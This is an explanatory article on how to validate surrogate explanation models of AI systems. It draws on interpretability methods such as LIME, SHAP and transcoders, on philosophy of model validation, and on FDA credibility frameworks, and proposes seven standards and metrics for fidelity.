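# Validation criteria for surrogate explanation models of AI systems

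## What a surrogate explanation model is

A surrogate explanation model is a simpler model that people build to understand an AI model too complex to read directly. Pion-Tonachini, Bouchard and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from learning machines*, call it "a model of a model". A neural network can hold billions of numerical weights, and a random forest can hold hundreds of decision trees. Reading through them will not show why the system refused a loan or flagged a scan. Researchers therefore build something readable, such as a short formula, a set of rules or a diagram of a few dozen steps, and study that instead. Below, f stands for the AI model and g for the surrogate.

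The surrogate g can give the same answers as f but compute them differently, so that a person who reads g learns something false about f. The two most important properties of g are therefore faithfulness, which is how correctly g represents the way f produces its outputs, and causal usefulness, which is how well g predicts the effects on f of stated changes to f's inputs or internal states. Both require more than output fidelity, which is how closely g's outputs match f's over a stated set of inputs.

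Lundberg and Lee (2017) argue in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that any explanation of a model's prediction is itself a model, so even a bar chart of important words counts as one. People can understand a simple model directly, but a complex one needs a separate "explanation model", which they define as any interpretable approximation of the original. Treating an explanation as a model means people can test it and find it wrong.

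### Surrogates fitted to inputs and outputs

To build the oldest kind of surrogate, a researcher treats f as a black box, feeding it inputs, recording the outputs and fitting a readable model to the pairs. In 1995, Craven and Shavlik extracted decision trees from neural networks with a method called TREPAN. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, fitted a tree to a random forest that predicts diabetes risk, and sampled extra inputs to keep the tree from overfitting. Each path from the top of the tree to a leaf reads as a rule, such as "if blood sugar is high and age is over 50, predict high risk". *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) merges the paths of one shallow tree into a single logical formula per class, then scores the formulas by the share of test cases on which they reproduce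 f's prediction.

A tree or rule set g is a surrogate in the plainest sense, since it takes the same inputs as f and returns the same kind of output. *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) calls trees and rule sets global surrogates when they approximate f over the whole training data. A local surrogate approximates f only near one input.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the best-known local surrogate, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). To explain why f classified a message as it did, LIME deletes random subsets of the words, runs f on each altered version, weights the results by their closeness to the original and fits a linear model with a handful of nonzero weights. Formally, it solves

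$$\xi(x) = \underset{g \in G}{\arg\min}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

where $G$ is the set of readable candidates, $\pi_x$ weights each altered input by its closeness to the original input $x$, $\mathcal{L}$ is the weighted squared error between g and f, and $\Omega$ penalises complexity. The small linear model is the surrogate, and it holds only near $x$. Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on a classifier that told posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The explanation of one prediction rested on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject.

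SHAP, the method of Lundberg and Lee, also yields a local linear surrogate:

$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i z'_i$$

Here $z'_i$ is 1 if input feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent, and $\phi_i$ is the feature's attribution, which measures how much it contributed to the output. In SHAP, $\phi_i$ is a Shapley value, a quantity from game theory. It is the change in the expected output of f when feature $i$ is revealed, averaged over every order in which the features can be revealed one at a time. Lundberg and Lee prove that only one choice of attributions meets three conditions. The attributions and $\phi_0$ must add up to the output $f(x)$. Absent features must receive zero. If f changes so that a feature's contribution increases or stays the same, whichever other features are present, its attribution must not fall. Users mostly see SHAP as a ranked bar chart, whose bars are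 the coefficients of a surrogate with no term for interactions between features.

### Surrogates built from the model's internals

Fitting a surrogate g to the inputs and outputs of a model f does not show the mechanism of f, meaning the intermediate steps that turn an input into an output and how those steps depend on each other. Other methods start from activations, the lists of numbers that a network's layers compute while producing an output.

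Concept-based explanations describe activations in terms people already use. With TCAV, for example, a researcher collects pictures of stripes, trains a linear classifier to find the direction in activation space that distinguishes them from other pictures, and measures how sensitive the output "zebra" is to movement along that direction. These sensitivities don't predict the model's outputs, so they are a surrogate only in a loose sense. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) made the idea stricter in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*. They keep only an input's scores on a chosen set of concepts, map those scores back into the network, run the remaining layers and measure how much of f's above-chance accuracy this preserves. If it preserves nearly all of it, the concepts and the remaining layers together form a working substitute for f. *Causal Proxy Models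 for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) describes a separate network trained to imitate f on both the original input and counterfactual versions in which a concept has a different value.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that a researcher hypothesises carries out one behaviour. Its parts belong to f, so it is not an imitation of f. It becomes a surrogate when the researcher ablates the rest of the network, by removing the other parts or giving them neutral values or values from another input, and offers what remains as an account of the whole network. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that these direct circuit methods do not yet scale to the largest language models, so researchers trace circuits in a modified copy of the model instead.

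That copy is a replacement model. Most language models alternate attention layers, which move information between words, with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each word's information separately and are hard to read. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, keep the attention layers and swap the MLPs for a "cross-layer transcoder", a network trained to imitate them with only a few of its units active at a time. These units, called features, often correspond to a recognisable concept. If $a^{\ell'}$ lists the feature activations at layer $\ell'$, the imitation of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

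$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

so every feature can write to its own layer and to all later ones, through the learned weights $W_{\text{dec}}$. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) separates two things such a substitute might do well: reconstruct the output of one layer, or replace the original when all the substituted layers run together. To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues freeze the attention patterns and add correction terms until the copy's output equals that of f exactly. They warn that even then the copy may use different mechanisms. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, draw the consequence that the explanation is in the first place an explanation of the substitute. They compare the practice to biology, where researchers study a convenient model organism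 and argue by similarity to the animal they care about.

Text descriptions of activations replace a single internal state with English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains two adapted copies of a language model together. The verbalizer turns an activation $h$ into a short text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation $\hat{h}$. Training reduces the squared distance $\|h - \hat{h}\|^2$. The text is a surrogate in the sense that it should carry the same information as the activation, but the objective does not require its sentences to be true.

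The last kind of surrogate may be as complex as the model it stands in for. Many companies sell access to a language model without releasing its weights, so outsiders study an open model instead and hope that the findings carry over. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) calls this the surrogate problem. Researchers can look inside the open model and run any experiment on it, but the results may not apply to the closed one. Chlenski and colleagues found that models that give the same answer often differ in which parts of the prompt drove it.

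### Distilled models and emulators

Engineers build two other kinds of stand-in with much the same tools. A distilled model is a small network trained on the outputs of a large one so that it can run on cheaper hardware. An emulator approximates a slow simulation. For example, a fluid-dynamics program may take too long to run for every candidate wing shape, so an engineer runs it on a sample of shapes, fits an emulator to the results and uses the emulator to search the candidates. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2026) uses "surrogate" for emulators and expressly not for the interpretable proxies of explainable machine learning. Much of the survey covers ways to explain emulators, which are often opaque themselves, so an emulator can also be the f that a surrogate explanation model g explains.

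Distilled models, emulators and explanatory surrogates have different purposes, so different things count as failure. A distilled model can compute its outputs differently from the original model and still succeed if the outputs are right. So can an emulator, if it is accurate over the designs an engineer will try. An explanatory surrogate that works differently from the original model fails even if its outputs match, because its purpose is to show how the original model reaches them.

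### The 2021 proposal for scientifically validated surrogates

Pion-Tonachini and colleagues built a research programme around that difference. They wanted to know whether scientists could learn about nature from AI models that predict well. For instance, they ask whether AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, contains knowledge about folding that no human has, and how anyone could extract it. They propose deriving surrogates from such models and validating them the way scientists validate hypotheses. A small model that only reproduces the outputs of f on a dataset does not qualify. In their words, "Matching a response is not equivalent to matching the mechanism". A surrogate that matches only the response can give wrong answers to counterfactual questions, which ask what would have happened under conditions that the data do not contain.

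They divide a model into two functions applied in turn:

$$f = h \circ r$$

The representation $r$ turns raw input into the quantities the model works with, and the decision function $h$ turns those quantities into an output. In a neural network, $r$ might be every layer except the last, and $h$ the last. A good surrogate would make both explicit. In a hypothetical example from bioengineering, $r$ would link groups of genetic variants to the flow through particular metabolic pathways, and $h$ would link those flows, and their interactions, to the amount of product a cell makes. A biologist could test each link in the laboratory. A researcher can divide a network after any layer, or even let $r$ leave the input unchanged and $h$ do all the computation, so a claim about "the" representation of $f$ depends on the division chosen.

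The same division underlies their criticism of saliency maps, which highlight the pixels with most influence on a decision. These maps show individual features but not their interactions, and they give some insight into $r$ without connecting it to $h$. The researchers who used them also had not validated them counterfactually, which left little reason to believe them. Additive surrogates share some of these problems. LIME runs f on altered inputs, which provides some counterfactual evidence, but a sum of separate contributions cannot express an interaction.

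Pion-Tonachini and colleagues cite chemistry as a precedent. The equations of quantum mechanics were known by 1929 but were too hard to solve for most molecules, so chemists developed approximate models consistent with the theory and tested them. AI poses the opposite difficulty, since f is easy to compute but hard to understand. Their proposal sets an aim more than a procedure. They give no numerical threshold and concede that methods for deriving such surrogates barely existed outside a few special cases. The most encouraging of these was work by Cranmer and colleagues, who extracted short equations from a neural network and found that the equations often extrapolated better than the network did.

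### The rectangle example

The proposal's example is a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, that learns to predict a rectangle's area from the lengths of two sides, $s_1$ and $s_2$. Suppose the side lengths in the training data are spread evenly between 1 and 10, and the forest becomes accurate over that range. Each tree compares the lengths with a series of thresholds and returns a stored number, and the forest averages those numbers without multiplying the two lengths.

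Now suppose that two people each offer a surrogate for this forest. One offers a decision tree with four leaves, which asks only whether each side is shorter than 5.5 and returns the average area for that case:

| | $s_2$ under 5.5 | $s_2$ 5.5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| $s_1$ under 5.5 | 10.6 | 25.2 |
| $s_1$ 5.5 or more | 25.2 | 60.1 |

The other offers the formula "area = side × side". For a rectangle of 2 by 9, the tree returns 25.2 and the formula returns 18, which is much closer to what an accurate forest returns. But the tree, like the forest, uses thresholds and stored averages, while the formula uses multiplication, which the forest does not contain. Pion-Tonachini and colleagues favour the formula because they expect it to hold for rectangles far outside the training range, where the forest fails. That is a good reason to prefer it as an account of rectangles, but a strange reason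 to prefer it as an account of the forest, since the formula would be right where the forest is wrong.

### Three relations to test

The disagreement over the two surrogates comes from treating separate relations as one. Faithfulness and causal usefulness concern the relation between the surrogate and the AI model. Testing this relation means comparing g with the forest, errors included, without using the true areas. An auditor who wants to know whether f is safe needs this relation to hold, because a surrogate that corrects f's mistakes would mislead the auditor by hiding them.

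Whether the forest gets areas right concerns the relation between the AI model and the world. Pion-Tonachini and colleagues reserve the word "explainability" for how a model works and "interpretability" for what it reveals about the world, though most authors use the terms interchangeably. Success in one relation does not guarantee success in the other. *Faithful to What?* (2025) reports a linear surrogate that closely matched a neural network for predicting medical insurance costs, with an agreement score of 0.92, but predicted the actual costs less accurately than the network did.

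The remaining relation is between the surrogate and its user. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a linear model with hundreds of weights is too complex to serve as an explanation for anyone, and that readability depends on the audience. A machine-learning practitioner may be able to read a small Bayesian network (a diagram of probabilistic dependencies), while a layperson may prefer a few weighted features. A surrogate can be unreadable even when the other relations hold. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), Vidal and Schiffer showed in 2020 that any random forest can be converted into a single decision tree that computes exactly the same function. For the rectangle forest, that tree would match every output, both inside and outside the training range, but it could easily be too large for anyone to read.

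## How scientists and engineers validate models

A surrogate g represents an AI model f much as a groundwater model represents an aquifer. Each is a simpler model built to reason about a complicated system, and people who didn't build it must decide how far to trust it. Earth scientists and engineers have debated such decisions for decades because the safety of waste sites, flood defences and medical implants depends on them. Most of the tests that a surrogate should pass come from that debate.

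### Four words for testing a model

Verification, validation, calibration and confirmation sound alike, and authors use them inconsistently. Engineers define them most clearly. *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2024), a webinar in which US Food and Drug Administration staff presented new guidance for makers of medical devices, distinguishes verification, which needs no real-world data, from validation, which does. To verify a model, an engineer checks that the software correctly solves the model's equations and estimates the numerical error from sources such as dividing time into steps. To validate the model, the engineer compares its output with observations of the real thing.

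Calibration means adjusting a model's parameters until its output fits some data. A good fit can increase trust in the model, but validation requires data that was not used to build it. Philosophers use the term "confirmation" for the support that a successful prediction gives a hypothesis, which is a matter of degree and falls short of proof.

The four-leaf tree from the rectangle example shows the difference. Its builder calibrated it by choosing 5.5 as the threshold and storing an average area in each leaf. Verifying it would mean checking that the program computes those averages correctly. Validating it as a surrogate would mean comparing its outputs with the forest's on rectangles not used to fit it. Each close match would be slight evidence that the tree can stand in for the forest.

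### The argument that nobody can validate a model of nature

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) use "verify" and "validate" strictly in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*. They define verifying a model as demonstrating that it is true, and argue that this is impossible for a model of a natural system. They argue that validating such a model is also impossible if validating means establishing that the model shows what really happens. Official bodies used the word in that sense. The International Atomic Energy Agency defined a validated model as one that provides "a good representation of the actual processes occurring in a real system", and the US Department of Energy adopted a similar definition when it assessed Yucca Mountain, a proposed nuclear waste site in Nevada.

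The first is that natural systems are open, so things outside the model can affect the result. Oreskes and colleagues imagine someone who says, "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper." It rains, but the speaker is out because their mother has died. The statement described the speaker's intention truthfully but incompletely. Groundwater models have incomplete inputs. A modeller needs to know how easily water passes through the rock in every block of the model, and a block may be metres or kilometres across. Hydrologists measure much smaller samples, and how those measurements relate to the values for whole blocks is uncertain. Drilling everywhere would not help, since closely spaced holes can change how water moves through the rock.

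Modellers fill such gaps with assumptions, which philosophers call auxiliary hypotheses. If $H$ is the main hypothesis, $A_1, \dots, A_n$ are the auxiliary ones and $O$ is the predicted observation, every test has the form

$$(H \land A_1 \land \dots \land A_n) \Rightarrow O$$

When $O$ fails to occur, at least one statement on the left is false, but logic does not show which.

The second premise is that model results are non-unique, meaning that more than one model can produce the same output. Before geologists accepted plate tectonics, they knew that Africa and South America had related animals, and they considered drifting continents and vanished land bridges equally good explanations. A single model can also be right by accident when two wrong assumptions cancel each other out, and often nobody can tell.

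Third, agreement with data does not entail truth. Finding the speaker at home and busy with the paper does not show that it is raining. Inferring $H$ from "$H$ implies $O$" and "$O$" is the mistake logicians call "affirming the consequent". The inference would be valid if $H$ were the only hypothesis that implied $O$, but non-uniqueness rules this out, so these two premises support the conclusion mainly in combination.

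The last premise is that scientists have incomplete access to what they model. They observe only part of the system, through instruments with assumptions built in, and they cannot observe the future. Errors too small to matter over the years on record can become large over centuries, and the system itself may change. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five studies that checked old groundwater forecasts against later events, and none of the five models had predicted accurately. This is a small sample from one field, and modellers had calibrated several of the models on short records, but hydrologists often have only short records.

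What remains is confirmation, which comes in degrees. It grows with the number of successful predictions and with their variety. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, shows why variety matters. For two rival models $H_1$ and $H_2$,

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid O)}{P(H_2 \mid O)} = \frac{P(O \mid H_1)}{P(O \mid H_2)} \times \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}$$

If both models make $O$ equally likely, the first ratio on the right is 1, so observing $O$ doesn't change the models' relative odds, however well they both predict it. More observations of this kind don't change the odds either. Only an observation to which the models assign different probabilities can favor one over the other.

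Oreskes and colleagues are especially critical of a common practice in hydrology, where modellers tune a model on one part of the data, run it on the other part and call the second step verification. The model usually fits the second part poorly, so the modellers adjust the parameters again, and the held-back data become more calibration data. Oreskes and colleagues call the result "forced empirical adequacy". Repeatedly adjusting a surrogate until it passes its held-out test turns the test data into calibration data in the same way.

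Oreskes and colleagues accept that their argument, taken literally, rules out verifying any empirical hypothesis. It therefore provides no way to distinguish a good groundwater model from a bad one. Its practical value lies in their advice to give up the yes-or-no verdict and report how well a model fits, under which conditions and compared with which alternatives. They also remark that they had never seen a paper in which researchers wrote that the data invalidated their model.

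### Adequacy for a purpose

The philosopher Wendy Parker shares the worry about overconfidence but thinks that "confirming the model" is also a mistake. Parker (2020) argues in *Model Evaluation* that modellers usually know from the start that their model is false, because they simplified it on purpose, so collecting evidence that it is true makes little sense. Calling a model confirmed also encourages people to trust its other results, including those that the simplifications distort. Parker proposes instead testing the hypothesis that the model is adequate for a stated purpose.

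Parker gives two definitions. A model M is adequate for purpose P in one instance if using M in that instance achieves P. It is adequate for P in a type of use, or context of use, C if people who use M in that way are very likely to achieve P. One can write the second condition as

$$\Pr(P \text{ achieved} \mid M \text{ used in } C) \geq \tau$$

where $\tau$ is the required reliability. Parker sets no value for it, since how likely success must be depends partly on how much the purpose matters.

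Suppose a climate scientist uses a model to judge whether greenhouse gases from human activity caused most of the warming since 1950, and correctly concludes that they did. The model was adequate in that instance, even if the same method would often fail for other changes in the climate. Similarly, an explanation that happens to be right about one loan decision is adequate for that decision, but the method that produced it may often fail for others.

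Reliability is the stronger property, and Parker illustrates it with storm surge, the local rise in sea level when a hurricane is near. The developers of a computer model want it to predict whether the surge at particular places on the US coast will exceed hazardous levels within 48 hours. The users are forecasters at the National Hurricane Center, who follow a set procedure in ordinary circumstances, with no power cuts and a climate like today's. If the model is adequate for this context of use, they will very probably predict correctly. This does not show that the model is adequate for other users, a different procedure or a much warmer climate.

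Adequacy therefore depends on how well the model, its target, the user, the method, the circumstances and the goal fit together. A model can represent its target very well and still fail. A delicate physical model for teaching may stop working because the room vibrates. A simplification in a forecasting model may amplify the errors its users commonly make when estimating the starting conditions. A set of equations may be very accurate but too complicated for its users to find the explanation in it. The huge decision tree that exactly reproduces the rectangle forest has the same problem.

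To test adequacy directly, an evaluator collects a sample of cases from the context of use and counts successes. Often this is impossible. For example, evaluators can't wait for a breach at a nuclear reactor to learn whether a model can predict how radioactive material would spread. They can test the model indirectly, on other materials in other places, but if the test sites were flat and the reactor stands among hills, success only weakly supports using the model for the reactor. Parker's main real-world example is a model of the Rhine delta that Haasnoot and colleagues built to compare water policies up to the year 2100. They checked parts of it against past water levels. They also changed the dikes in the model and asked experts and stakeholders whether the resulting drop in flood damage was plausible, because they could not test the change on the real dikes.

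For explanatory surrogates, the most serious objection to this view is that it undervalues accurate representation. If only success counts, a model whose errors cancel out is as good as one that gets each part right, and Parker agrees that this is true for some predictive purposes. But a purpose can include a condition on how the user succeeds. Someone may want to predict an event for roughly the right reasons, by taking account of the main factors that determine it. Accurate representation can also be a purpose in its own right, which is Parker's answer to the related complaint that the view suits only applied science. The view can therefore accommodate faithfulness. If g is meant to show how f reaches its outputs, cancelling errors count as failures even when all of g's outputs match f's.

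Parker also considers the objection that the view counts the faults of users and methods against the model. Parker replies that calling a model "inadequate" means only that it is inadequate for a particular use, and that the best remedy may be to improve the method or train the user.

A further objection is that adequacy is so demanding that evaluators can rarely establish it. Climate modellers, for instance, may be unable to show that a model predicts long-term change to within a given margin. Parker answers that they can then ask whether the model is adequate for something easier, such as revealing what might happen. This is sensible, but it is open to a complaint that Oreskes and colleagues made in 1994. Some of the scientists working on Yucca Mountain had proposed that a model need only be adequate for a given purpose, in that case compliance with federal regulations. Oreskes and colleagues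 replied that this assumes the regulations are adequate. When another hydrologist suggested relaxing a performance criterion that the data could never meet, they asked who decides what is acceptable. Parker's account does not answer that question. The usual protection is for evaluators to write the purpose down before the test and, if they later retreat to an easier one, to tell the people who rely on the model.

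### The engineering framework

Engineers have turned much of this into a procedure. In 2018 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published V&V 40, a standard for judging the credibility of computer models in medical device applications. The FDA's November 2023 guidance extends the standard to cases where laboratory bench tests are impractical. Credibility here means trust in a model's ability to predict, based on all available evidence. The guidance has nine steps: three to define the use and its risk, three to plan the tests, and three to carry them out and judge the results.

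The manufacturer first states the question of interest, which should be about the device or the patient, not the model. "Is the device safe?" is too broad. A better question is whether a metal implant will resist fatigue fracture under the worst expected radial loads. The manufacturer then describes the context of use: what the model covers, where its main inputs come from, which outputs matter, and what other evidence will help answer the question. For the implant, the manufacturer might combine simulated stresses with physical fatigue tests.

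The third step assesses model risk, the possibility that the model's results lead to a wrong decision that harms someone. It combines two ratings. Model influence is the weight of the model's results relative to other evidence, so a simulation used as the only evidence has high influence and one that supplements animal tests has less. Decision consequence is the harm a wrong answer would cause, from inconvenience to death. Neither rating measures how likely the model is to be wrong. Pras Pathmanathan of FDA explained in the webinar that rating decision consequence requires considering only the question of interest and what would follow from a wrong answer.

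In the fourth step, the manufacturer plans what kinds of evidence to gather. FDA recommends some evidence that the code is free of bugs, some on the size of the numerical error, and some on how well the model reproduces real-world data. The last kind requires a comparator, the data against which the model is compared. The comparator may be a bench experiment, an animal study, clinical data or statistics on a whole population of patients. For example, engineers use a bench test to check models that predict how much an implant will heat up inside an MRI scanner, because clinical data on this heating are very hard to get.

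The fifth step sets how rigorous each test should be. V&V 40 divides credibility into factors and gives each a scale. One factor is the number of samples in a bench experiment, and its scale runs from one sample, to several, to enough for statistical analysis. A medium-risk model would normally need the middle level.

The first is uncertainty in the model's inputs and in the comparator's measurements. Suppose a simulation predicts a safety factor of 1.3 for the implant, where anything below 1 means fracture. With an uncertainty of ±0.1 the implant passes, but with an uncertainty of ±0.5 the true value could be as low as 0.8.

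The second is applicability, the relevance of the validation tests to the context of use. A model that agrees with bench data under gentle loads may be of little use for predicting what happens under the worst loads, and more tests under gentle loads will not fix that.

In the sixth step, the manufacturer argues in advance that the planned evidence would be enough, and can ask FDA to comment on the plan. The manufacturer carries out the tests in the seventh step. In the eighth, it judges whether the results support using the model for the stated purpose, given the risk and any goals that were not met. In the ninth, it writes a report.

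No step produces a score for overall credibility. Brent Craven, another FDA scientist, told the webinar that the final judgement "is somewhat subjective sometimes". Manufacturers may also define their own factors and scales, which leaves room for the self-serving validation that Oreskes and colleagues criticised. As a safeguard, the manufacturer commits to the question, the risk and the level of rigour before seeing the results, and an outsider can read that commitment.

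### FDA's draft for AI models

FDA's 2023 guidance covers models built from first principles, such as the laws of mechanics. It excludes standalone machine learning and other purely statistical models. For a model that combines both kinds, FDA advises separating the two parts as far as possible and applying the guidance to the physical part.

FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, a draft from January 2025, fills part of the gap. It covers AI models that produce evidence about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. Its seven steps are defining the question of interest, defining the context of use, assessing model risk, developing a plan, carrying it out, recording the results and deciding whether the model is adequate. FDA took the concepts in the first three steps from V&V 40, which it notes was developed for physics-based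 models.

Two invented cases show how the risk rating works. Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a company wants an AI model to decide which trial participants may go home after a dose instead of spending 24 hours in hospital. The model alone decides, and a mistake could kill someone, so influence, consequence and overall risk are all high. For Drug B, an AI system checks images of vials to confirm that each holds the right volume. A wrong volume would also be serious, but the manufacturer separately measures a sample from every batch, so influence is low and overall risk is medium.

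Many machine-learning practitioners use "validation" to mean the stage at which they compare trained versions of a model and adjust its settings. In its draft, FDA calls this stage tuning and counts it as part of development. In V&V 40's terms, it is closer to calibration.

The document was still a draft in mid-2026, when Drug Discovery News' *FDA's Action Plan for AI in Drug Development* listed it as "still pending finalization". FDA has meanwhile published ten guiding principles, developed with the European Medicines Agency, on its page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*.

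FDA did not write either document for surrogate explanation models. The draft acknowledges that people may find it difficult to understand how an AI model reaches its conclusions, but its remedy is for companies to disclose how they developed the model. The framework still applies easily to surrogates, with f as the subject of the question and f's own behaviour as the comparator. Suppose an auditor fits a short list of rules to a hospital's triage model. The question of interest might be whether f gives patients lower priority because of their type of insurance. If the auditor uses the rules only to pick out suspicious cases, then runs f on pairs of patients who differ only in insurance, the surrogate has little influence on the conclusion. If the auditor clears the hospital because the rules don't mention insurance, the conclusion rests entirely on the surrogate, which then needs far stronger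 evidence to support it.

### Where the comparison with nature breaks down

Oreskes and colleagues end their argument about earth science models by saying that the same is no doubt true of many AI models. They were thinking of AI models as models of something in the world, and all their premises apply to AI models used that way. A surrogate instead represents the AI model itself, f, which is a computer program.

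The premise about openness is much weaker for f. Once training has stopped and the weights are fixed, the output of f depends on the input, the weights and any random numbers that the program draws, and a researcher with full access can record all of them. The researcher can also read every activation, replace any of them with another value and run f again as often as the budget allows. Working on a copy keeps the original from being damaged. The effect of a change to f can therefore be tested directly, whereas in the Rhine delta study experts had to judge whether the effect of a higher dike looked plausible.

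Oreskes and colleagues write that people build models because they lack full access to what they are modelling. The obstacle with f, the AI system being explained, is its complexity.

Verification in the strict sense is possible for small models. The rectangle forest's output is constant between neighbouring thresholds. If the forest and a surrogate tree together use 100 different thresholds for each side, they divide all possible rectangles into 101 × 101 = 10,201 cells. A program can compare the two models in every cell, and the result would be a proof about their outputs rather than a confirmation.

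Large models have too many possible inputs to test them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about $10^{94}$ possible prompts of just 20 pieces. Researchers have to test a sample, which can give evidence but not proof that g and f agree on every input. But they know exactly what they sampled from, which a geologist seldom does. If g and f agree on 1,000 inputs drawn at random from the evaluation distribution, then with 95% confidence they disagree on less than about 0.3% of that distribution.

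Even knowing the output of f for every input does not establish a unique explanation of how f computes it, since two models can agree on every input and compute their answers differently, as the forest and its single-tree equivalent do. Intervening on the internal states of f can rule out some rival explanations, but more than one may remain.

The other difficulties return when f is a commercial product. Outsiders can send prompts to a closed model but can't inspect its weights or activations, and the company may replace the model without telling them. Findings from an open model may not apply to the closed one. A deployed system may also search the web or call other software, in which case its behaviour depends on things that nobody recorded.

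Inputs also change, even when f does not. FDA lists "data drift", a difference between the inputs a model receives in use and those it was trained on, among the particular problems of AI. It can make the surrogate unreliable as well as the model. Suppose users of the rectangle forest, which was trained on sides between 1 and 10, start to enter rectangles of 50 by 50. The forest stores no value above those of its largest training cases, so it returns just under 100. The four-leaf tree returns 60.1, and the formula "area = side × side" returns 2,500. Tests on sides between 1 and 10 could not have shown how far the formula departs from the forest outside that range.

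### Seven standards for a surrogate

These arguments and procedures support seven standards. None has a universal pass mark, because the evidence required rises with the surrogate's influence and the harm a wrong decision would do. The standards also establish different things. Agreement on new cases alone shows only output fidelity. Testing predictions under intervention gives direct evidence about causal usefulness, and also about faithfulness if the interventions change the internal states of f.

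1. Stated purpose. Before testing g, its builders say which question about f it should answer, for which users, and what part it will play in their decision.
2. Agreement on new cases. The outputs of g match those of f on inputs that nobody used to build or adjust g.
3. Domain of validity. The builders say over which inputs and conditions they expect the match to hold, and they test g across that range, including its edges.
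4. Correct predictions under intervention. Someone uses g to predict what a specific change to an input or internal state will do to f, then makes the change and compares.
5. Comparison with rivals. Other surrogates, including very simple ones, face the same tests, and the tests include cases on which the candidates disagree.
6. Checks on the procedure. The software does what its description promises, and the method gives the right answer when researchers apply it to a model whose workings they already know.
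7. Stated uncertainty. The builders report how far their results could vary with the sample of inputs, with random choices in the method and with the settings they picked.

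## Agreement with the model's outputs

Agreement on new cases is the easiest of the seven standards to test. Anyone who can run both f and g can give them the same inputs and compare the outputs, without looking inside f. The score depends on how the tester measures a mismatch and which inputs they choose, and both vary across published scores.

### Measuring a mismatch

When f returns a probability, such as the chance that a patient has a disease, a tester can average the squared difference between the two models. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, calls this average a fidelity loss:

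$$D_\mu(g,f) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}\left[(g(x)-f(x))^2\right]$$

Here $\mu$ is the evaluation distribution, which consists of the inputs on which the tester compares the models and their weights, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over $\mu$. A loss of zero means that the surrogate agrees perfectly with $f$, even where $f$ is wrong.

Many researchers measure agreement by accuracy, the share of inputs to which the surrogate g and the original model f give the same label. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, cites 34 works that compare a surrogate's outputs with the original model's, using accuracy, squared error, correlation and other measures. Accuracy ignores how confident f is, since probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 both become "yes". It can also be high for a useless surrogate. If f flags 1% of payments as fraud, a surrogate that never flags anything agrees with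 f 99% of the time. Some researchers therefore compute agreement separately for each class, and this surrogate would score zero on the payments that f flags.

Readers also have to check whether a higher or lower score is better. *ExplainReduce* (2025) defines "fidelity" as the average error, so lower fidelity is, "somewhat paradoxically", better. For models that return several class probabilities, it measures error with the squared Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the probabilities and so gives more weight to changes in small ones. For example, a change from 0.01 to 0.05 counts about twenty times as much as a change from 0.50 to 0.54.

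Another common measure is $R^2$, which compares the error of g with the variation in f:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_x (f(x)-g(x))^2}{\sum_x (f(x)-\bar f)^2}$$

where $\bar f$ is the average output of f on the test inputs. A perfect surrogate scores 1, one that always returns $\bar f$ scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. The same error can produce very different values of $R^2$. A mean squared error of 0.01 gives 0.9 where the outputs of f have a variance of 0.1, and 0 where they have a variance of 0.01.

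An $R^2$ close to 1 does not guarantee a good decision either. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026) proves this with an example. Suppose f gives 500 candidates a value of 1 and another 500 a value of 0. The surrogate g matches f on all of them except one of the zeros, to which it gives 1.1. Its $R^2$ is 0.995, but anyone who uses g to choose the best candidate will pick that one, which has the lowest value under f. A surrogate with a very low $R^2$ can also lead to the right choice. If f gives two candidates 0 and 1 and g gives them 0 and 10, $R^2$ is −161, but g still picks the better candidate.

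### Disagreement as a forecasting loss

Squared disagreement has a useful interpretation, which Burger takes from the scoring of weather forecasts. The Brier score of a forecast is $(p-y)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast probability of an event and $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Imagine that f is exactly right about the probabilities, so that at input $x$ the event $Y$ happens with probability $f(x)$. Someone who forecasts $g(x)$ instead can expect a score of

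$$\mathbb{E}[(g-Y)^2] = f(1-g)^2 + (1-f)g^2 = (g-f)^2 + f(1-f)$$

If an event occurs with probability $f(x)$, a forecast of $f(x)$ has an expected Brier score of $f(1-f)$, which comes from chance alone. Forecasting $g(x)$ instead adds $(g-f)^2$, the expected Brier-score regret. The calculation assumes $f$ is right only to set it as the standard of comparison, so a low regret is not evidence that $f$'s forecasts are accurate.

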